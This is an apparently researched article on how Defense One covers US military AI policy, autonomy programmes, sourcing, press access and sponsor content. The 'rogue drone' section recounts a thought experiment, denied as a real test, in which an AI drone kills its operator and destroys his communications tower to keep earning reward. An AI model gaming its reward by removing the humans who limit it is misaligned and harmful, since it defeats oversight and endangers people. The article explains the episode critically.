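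Tucker's stories on White House AI directives date from the Biden years, when the directives listed duties and prohibitions that a reporter could go through one by one. NSPM-11 leaves most of the detail to later texts, including a classified annex, so a reporter has much less detail to examine.

### The ethics principles

Tucker's best-timed story on military AI rules was about the Pentagon's ethics principles. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, approved a draft on 31 October 2019. The board proposed that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It could only make recommendations, and for more than three months the Pentagon did not say whether it would accept them.

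The draft principles were already public when Tucker reported on 18 February 2020, citing unnamed officials, that the department would soon adopt them and would follow the draft closely. Defence Secretary Mark Esper's memorandum adopting the principles is dated 21 February, and the Pentagon announced the adoption on 24 February, six days after Tucker's report.

He was right about the content too. The Pentagon kept all five headings in the same order, but it changed some of the wording beneath them. Under "responsible", the board had wanted people to answer for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems, and the Pentagon dropped "outcomes". Under "equitable", the board had asked for deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias, and the Pentagon promised deliberate steps to "minimize" it. In its last principle, the board had called for a way to switch off systems that show "unintended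 escalatory or other behavior". The Pentagon shortened this to "unintended behavior", which covers the same cases but no longer specifically mentions the risk that a machine might start or widen a fight.

Each edit is small, and some may have come from lawyers who wanted promises the department could keep. Reducing bias is more realistic than avoiding it altogether. But the Pentagon now applies the weaker wording to weapons, because the 2023 directive reprints the five principles as adopted.

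### From a simulated dogfight to drone wingmen

On 20 August 2020 Tucker covered the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest run by the research agency DARPA, under the headline *An AI Just Beat a Human F-16 Pilot In a Dogfight — Again*. Eight teams had written programs to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat with guns only. The programs first fought one another, and the winner came from a small company, Heron Systems. It then fought an experienced Air Force pilot, who used a simulator and a virtual-reality headset, and won all five rounds.

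The program had been trained by deep reinforcement learning. It flew simulated fights repeatedly, received a reward for good results, and gradually changed its choices to increase that reward. The method suits a simulated dogfight because a crash does no damage and the computer can start the next fight immediately. The "again" in the headline refers to a 2016 win in simulated combat by a different program over a retired Air Force colonel.

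The simulator removed much of what makes air combat hard, so the 5–0 score is less impressive than it sounds. The program always had its opponent's exact position and speed. A pilot in a real aircraft has to work these out from sensors and his own eyes, and may lose sight of the enemy. Neither side had missiles, which decide most modern air fights, or wingmen. Heron's program won largely by aiming extremely well in head-on passes, a tactic that training rules forbid for human pilots because they could collide. The program also faced only one human pilot, in a single afternoon.

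DARPA had always meant the contest to prepare for a longer programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which put the software into a real aircraft. In December 2022 AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, over California. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, at first defensively and then in head-on passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of about 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

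DARPA did not disclose who won. The result matters less than it would in a contest, because the engineers mainly wanted to know whether a learned program could fly safely near another aircraft and obey the training rules that the 2020 program had been free to ignore. The flights are much better evidence than AlphaDogfight that the technique works outside a computer, but they don't show how it would cope with an enemy who jams its sensors.

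In June 2026 the Air Force awarded contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Whether they need senior review under Directive 3000.09 is harder to decide than it was for the X-62A, which was exempt because it was an experiment. If a pilot in the crewed fighter selects each target, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt, however well it flies itself. If it also had a mode in which it chose its own targets, it would need review, even if the Air Force rarely meant to use that mode. Headlines about an AI beating a pilot concern only its flying, which is a separate ability from selecting targets.

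### Replicator and the management of drones

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary who had approved the 2023 directive, announced the Replicator initiative that August. She promised that the Pentagon would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, in several domains, within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press on how the short timeline might affect weapons that choose their own targets.

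When Replicator's 24 months ran out in August 2025, the Pentagon had reportedly fielded hundreds of drones, far short of the programme's own goal. The number of drones doesn't show how far the programme advanced autonomy. The Switchblade 600, the first weapon the Pentagon publicly named for Replicator, is a flying munition whose operator picks the target on a screen, so it can count towards the total without being autonomous under the directive's definition.

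The Pentagon wants more autonomy partly because one operator cannot steer a swarm of a hundred aircraft. In an October 2016 test, three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones, which flew in formation and made decisions together. In June 2026, Defense One reported that a Navy drone boat had rescued a helicopter crew at sea, apparently for the first time.

Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported on 2 July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. This portfolio manager's job is to run programmes, and the post does not replace the officials who decide whether an autonomous weapon may go ahead. The word "management" in the full headline is therefore accurate, but the phrase "new oversight", coming four weeks after NSPM-11, could lead a reader to expect new checks on autonomous weapons.

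The July arrangement soon became part of a larger change. By October, Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, were covering plans for a new drone warfare command.

### Ukraine, Gaza and international rules

In a June 2026 headline, Defense One mostly credited robots for Ukraine's new talk of winning the war. "Robots" covers both drones that a soldier steers by video and drones that find targets themselves, and only the second kind raises the questions in Directive 3000.09. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what was probably the first lethal use of the second kind, two years earlier near Bakhmut. Ten drones killed at least two soldiers after AI had identified the targets.

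In Gaza, the controversy concerns software that recommends targets. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. Because a person approved the strike, a weapon used this way would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A reporter who asked only whether the weapon was autonomous would therefore miss the problem.

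Tucker has followed the UN talks on autonomous weapons since they began. His 2014 story on moral robots opened with the first meeting, and in November 2017 he reported Russia's opposition in *Russia to the United Nations: Don't Try to Stop Us From Building Killer Robots*. In November 2026, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments in Geneva had agreed on 21 November to start work on international rules and had given experts two years to draft them. The governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

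## How Defense One gets its stories, and how far they can be relied on

Defense One gets most of its AI news from interviews with named officials, conversations with unnamed officials, government documents, and conferences, some of which it organises itself. A story's reliability depends a good deal on which of these sources the reporter used.

### Interviews, unnamed officials and documents

When an official speaks on the record, readers know who is responsible for a claim, but the official is often describing a programme he runs. Shanahan supplied the Maven accuracy figures in 2017, and Stanley supplied the count of older systems that Maven had replaced by 2026. In both stories, Defense One quoted no analyst who had used the software and could say whether the number matched their experience.

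Defense One's unnamed sources have been reliable about decisions the Pentagon had already made or nearly made. Tucker used such sources to report Shanahan's move to the JAIC and the coming adoption of the ethics principles, and other reporting or the Pentagon confirmed each story within a week. His sources were less reliable when they estimated that replacing Claude could take a year or longer. An official who has seen a draft memo knows what is in it, but in February 2026 officials had little experience removing a large language model from classified networks. Anyone who wanted to keep Claude also had a reason to overstate how long removal would take, and readers cannot judge an unnamed source's motives.

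Documents are the easiest source to check. Anyone can compare the Agent Network story with its press release, or the Maven stories with Work's 2017 memo, and see what the reporters left out or got wrong. But most AI documents the Pentagon publishes are announcements, which seldom mention failures.

### Summits and other events

In 2018, Defense One turned Robert Work's appearance at its own technology summit into a story about his reply to the Google protesters. The reporter took the objections to Work's argument from a later panel at the same summit. Including these critics improved the story, but relying on the summit also limited it, because a reporter who works from the programme will mostly quote people the organisers invited.

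GovExec's *Autonomy Is Changing Defense* (2026) recounts a webinar in which Williams discussed autonomous systems with Jon Hemler of Forecast International, GovExec's market-research firm. It ends by promoting GovExec's 2026 Tech Summit, scheduled for 16 June in Arlington, Virginia. Hemler asked how pilots, who spend hours after a mission going over their mistakes, would do this when one of the pilots was a program. Although the webinar was a marketing event, Williams was cautious. "We're not quite at this robot fighting robot war yet," she said, and she warned that a demonstration proves little about a mission on which lives depend.

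The speakers Defense One booked for one of its events around the end of 2024 included the Air Force's head of acquisition, the official in charge of autonomy at the Defense Innovation Unit, and Rob Wittman, vice chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. Defense One labelled each of them an "Editorial Speaker". It did not give that label to Michael Nagata, a retired general who advises the contractor CACI, perhaps because CACI was paying to take part.

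The labels on moderators are less helpful. Tucker, Peniston and Williams were labelled "Editorial Moderators", but so was Daniela Fayer, GovExec's group publisher for defence, whose job is commercial.

Tucker runs Genius Machines, the quarterly series on military AI, which gives him time with people who are otherwise hard to reach. He also reports on the officials and companies he needs as guests. This might make a journalist gentler with them, though nothing in his published work shows that it has.

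### The "rogue drone" of 2023

In May 2023 Col. Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that turned on its operator. He said the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human's permission to strike. When the operator refused, the drone could not score, so it killed him. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried his orders.

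The society published Hamilton's remarks in a blog post. Vice and Insider picked them up, according to Gizmodo, and the story spread quickly on Twitter. Specialist defence sites repeated it too, including TWZ in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* and Task & Purpose in *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*.

The Air Force had run no such simulation, as its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said on 2 June. Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) led with her denial that day. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He was franker than Stefanek, who had suggested that people probably took him out of context. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), from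 the British fact-checker Full Fact, traced the claim to the conference.

DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) explained that Hamilton had used the scenario to argue that nobody should discuss AI without discussing ethics. The scenario illustrates a real training problem, in which a program rewarded only for hits may treat the person who limits its hits as an obstacle. But because it was a thought experiment and not a simulation, it shows only that this could happen, not that an actual program had done it.

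It is unclear what Defense One published that week, so the episode can't be used to judge its reporters, but it does show that the kind of source they use can be unreliable. Hamilton was a named officer speaking in public about his own field, and he was still wrong about whether a test had taken place. Gizmodo pointed out that his story never included the type of simulation or the name of the program. Shanahan's account of Maven in December 2017 also came from a single officer, but he gave the model of drone, the size of the team and the number of software updates. Readers can give more weight to a claim with such details because other people can check them.

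### The Pentagon's 2025 press rules

Pentagon correspondents used to walk freely through much of the building, where they could meet officials without an appointment. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced new conditions for press badges and gave news organisations until 15 October to sign. Reporters would need an escort to visit most offices. Military and civilian staff would need approval before releasing any information, even if unclassified.

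The memo's most contentious rule was that a reporter could lose their badge for encouraging an employee to disclose non-public information without permission. A public appeal for tips, aimed at Pentagon staff, could count as encouragement. The memo did not require reporters to submit articles for approval, and it acknowledged that the First Amendment generally protects a journalist who receives classified information. Axios' *What the new Pentagon media rules actually say* (2025) goes through the memo clause by clause.

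The Pentagon argued that press rights do not override its need to keep sensitive information confidential, and that asking the government for information is different from urging an employee to break the law. Hegseth also wanted press access to work as it does at the White House. Officials called the rules "common sense", Bauder (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Journalists turn in access badges, exit Pentagon*.

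The Pentagon had softened its demands during negotiations. The Pentagon Press Association (2025) acknowledged that by 8 October reporters no longer had to say they agreed with the policy, only that they understood it. When news organisations still refused, the chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, accused them of moving the goalposts, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post, NYT and More Reject Trump’s Revised Pentagon Press Policy*.

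Defense One and seven competitors, including Breaking Defense, Defense News and Inside Defense, rejected the Pentagon's new press access policy. In a joint statement, *Defense Trade Press Statement on Media Restrictions at the Pentagon* (Defense One, 2025), they called the policy vague, said it appeared to contravene the First Amendment, and objected that it threatened reporters for asking legitimate questions. Tony Bertuca, who had been a credentialed Pentagon reporter for 15 years, told readers in *Wave of news outlets reject Pentagon's new press access policy* (2025) that the policy would affect him.

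The Pentagon was right that a signature did not mean agreement. But its definition of solicitation included "direct communications with specific" employees that encouraged them to share non-public information. Calling an official to ask whether the defence secretary was about to adopt a set of ethics principles could count as solicitation, and reporting like Tucker's depends on such calls.

Reporters who would not sign the Pentagon's new press rules had to hand in their badges by 5 pm on 15 October 2025. Defense One's staff therefore lost routine access to the building but kept their sources. CJR's *The Pentagon Press Corps Is Gone* (2025) reported that some journalists expected military reporting to improve. Three weeks later Defense One covered Hegseth's speech to defence executives at the National War College, in which he told them to invest more of their own money or take their business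 elsewhere. A defence official explained Claude's place on the classified networks to Tucker in February 2026, and an intelligence security official discussed Agent Network with the site that June. The loss of access is harder to measure, because nobody can count the stories that would have begun with a chance meeting in a corridor.

### Advertising and sponsor content

Defense One is free to read, so its income has to come from elsewhere. In its early years it sold advertising and sponsor content and relied heavily on events, according to Digiday's *Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz with Defense One*. Its advertisers since 2013 had included AT&T, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Northrop Grumman, which makes military aircraft and drones. Fayer, then its publisher, told Digiday that the quality of an audience sometimes mattered more than its size. An advertising executive at another firm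 said marketers in this field wanted to reach "just a few people who can affect legislation or regulation".

Defense One now places sponsor content close to its news. In October 2026, the menu above Tucker's analysis of the Pentagon's new autonomy command listed a news topic, "AI & Autonomy", and a paid one, "Sponsored: Autonomous Airpower", without the sponsor's name. Two of the six articles promoted at the top of the same page were sponsor content, including "Cyber Defense at Machine Speed".

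This money could bias coverage, because contractors gain if the Pentagon buys autonomous systems quickly, and a site that depends on contractors has a reason not to annoy them. The other promoted sponsor article was about why "ATO timelines" were still delaying mission software. An ATO, or authority to operate, is the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network, and software companies want it sooner. Croxton's news story on Maven that September also covered slow approvals but not error rates. Officials complain about slow approvals too, so this does not show that an advertiser influenced him.

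The usual defence is that the site labels paid material, that reporters do not sell advertising, and that they publish stories their advertisers and sources dislike. The site does label paid material clearly. But its editorial and commercial staff are not fully separate, since Konkel holds both an editorial and a commercial post, and a publisher moderates panels.

Critical stories are the best evidence of Defense One's independence, but a story that embarrasses the Pentagon does not show that reporters are free to embarrass a contractor. For example, Defense One's *Defense Systems* page promoted a survey in which only 9 per cent of Army civilians found Hegseth's leadership motivating. The Agent Network story is a better test because it named the main contractors and quoted outsiders who doubted their kind of product. So is the 2018 report that Google had hidden from its workers its interest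 in a Pentagon cloud contract.

There is no public evidence that an advertiser has changed or stopped a Defense One story. Nobody seems to have published a proper study, which would compare the site's treatment of companies that advertise with its treatment of similar companies that don't. If advertising does have an effect, it is more likely to be on which subjects the site covers. A company with a new product has a reason to call a reporter, while people who think the Pentagon should not buy the product rarely have a publicist to pitch their view.

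### The Ideas section

Ideas publishes commentary by people outside the newsroom. Its pieces are arguments, and readers should not cite them as Defense One's reporting.

The 2026 commentary *Pentagon leaders called Claude AI 'woke.' Tests show otherwise* took Anthropic's side in its dispute with the Pentagon. According to Defense One's summary, it argued that the blacklist deprived the government of one of the most neutral and capable AI models. Officials had argued that Claude was politically slanted and that Anthropic could not be trusted as a military supplier.

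The commentary answers only the first of those charges. Tests of political neutrality measure how a model responds to questions on disputed subjects. In September the appeals court accepted the security argument that the company could later change a model the military depends on, and those tests cannot show whether it could. The article does show that the site will publish a direct attack on Pentagon policy.

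### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026. Several outlets covered the speech, which makes it useful for comparing them.

The Military Times group was first to report the new command, at 5:01 pm Washington time, in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). DefenseScoop followed 45 minutes later. Defense One published *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, by its executive editor (Peniston, 2026), two hours after the first report.

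Defense One's headline was the most accurate of the three because Peniston used the word "plans". DefenseScoop's headline, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), presented the command as already created, though Vincent wrote in the story that the Pentagon still needed legislation and was aiming for 1 October 2027. Peniston's subheading was less precise than his headline, since it called the organisation "the military's 12th combatant command" (a headquarters that directs forces from several services) before Congress had authorised it.

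Vincent explained that Hegseth wanted the command to buy drones as well as direct their use, with "service-like authorities", or some of the powers that the Army and Navy have. A team called Project Agincourt would spend a year preparing for the command under Owen West, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Each military department would also create new career paths for specialists in autonomy.

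A week after the speech, Tucker (2026) analysed the plan in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*. He thought the command would have a big task but would not start from scratch, and looked to the Patriot air-defence system and Maven for lessons. Patriot is a sensible choice because it can engage targets automatically, and in 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft by mistake.

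On 14 October Hegseth discussed the plan with the service secretaries at the Army's main annual convention in Washington, and Myers and Tucker reported that each service would set up its own component of the command. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026), published on 25 October, was the most sceptical story. The start-up money was to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but it was doubtful that the bill would pass.

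DefenseScoop then obtained a one-page memo that Defense One did not have. West and Strasiser had sent it to senior leaders on 30 November. They wanted to agree the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. According to the memo, the defence secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress did not pass a law. The Pentagon might therefore go ahead with part of the plan without waiting for Congress, which neither the speech nor the first reports had made clear.

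DefenseScoop reported on this subject sooner and had the better document, but Defense One looked more closely at whether the plan would work, so a reader following the command would want both.

Other defence outlets are useful for different reasons. Breaking Defense, owned by the New York company Breaking Media, has a larger newsroom than Defense One, with a reporter for each of the main services and bureau chiefs abroad. It has also hired Ben Watson, who wrote The D Brief for years. Defense News, an older title from the publisher of Military Times, covers weapons programmes and the defence industry and competes for many of the same readers and advertisers. War on the Rocks mostly publishes arguments by specialists. In *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, for example, Goncharuk (2025) calls for Western militaries to move quickly to machines that can perceive, decide and act without GPS or a data link.
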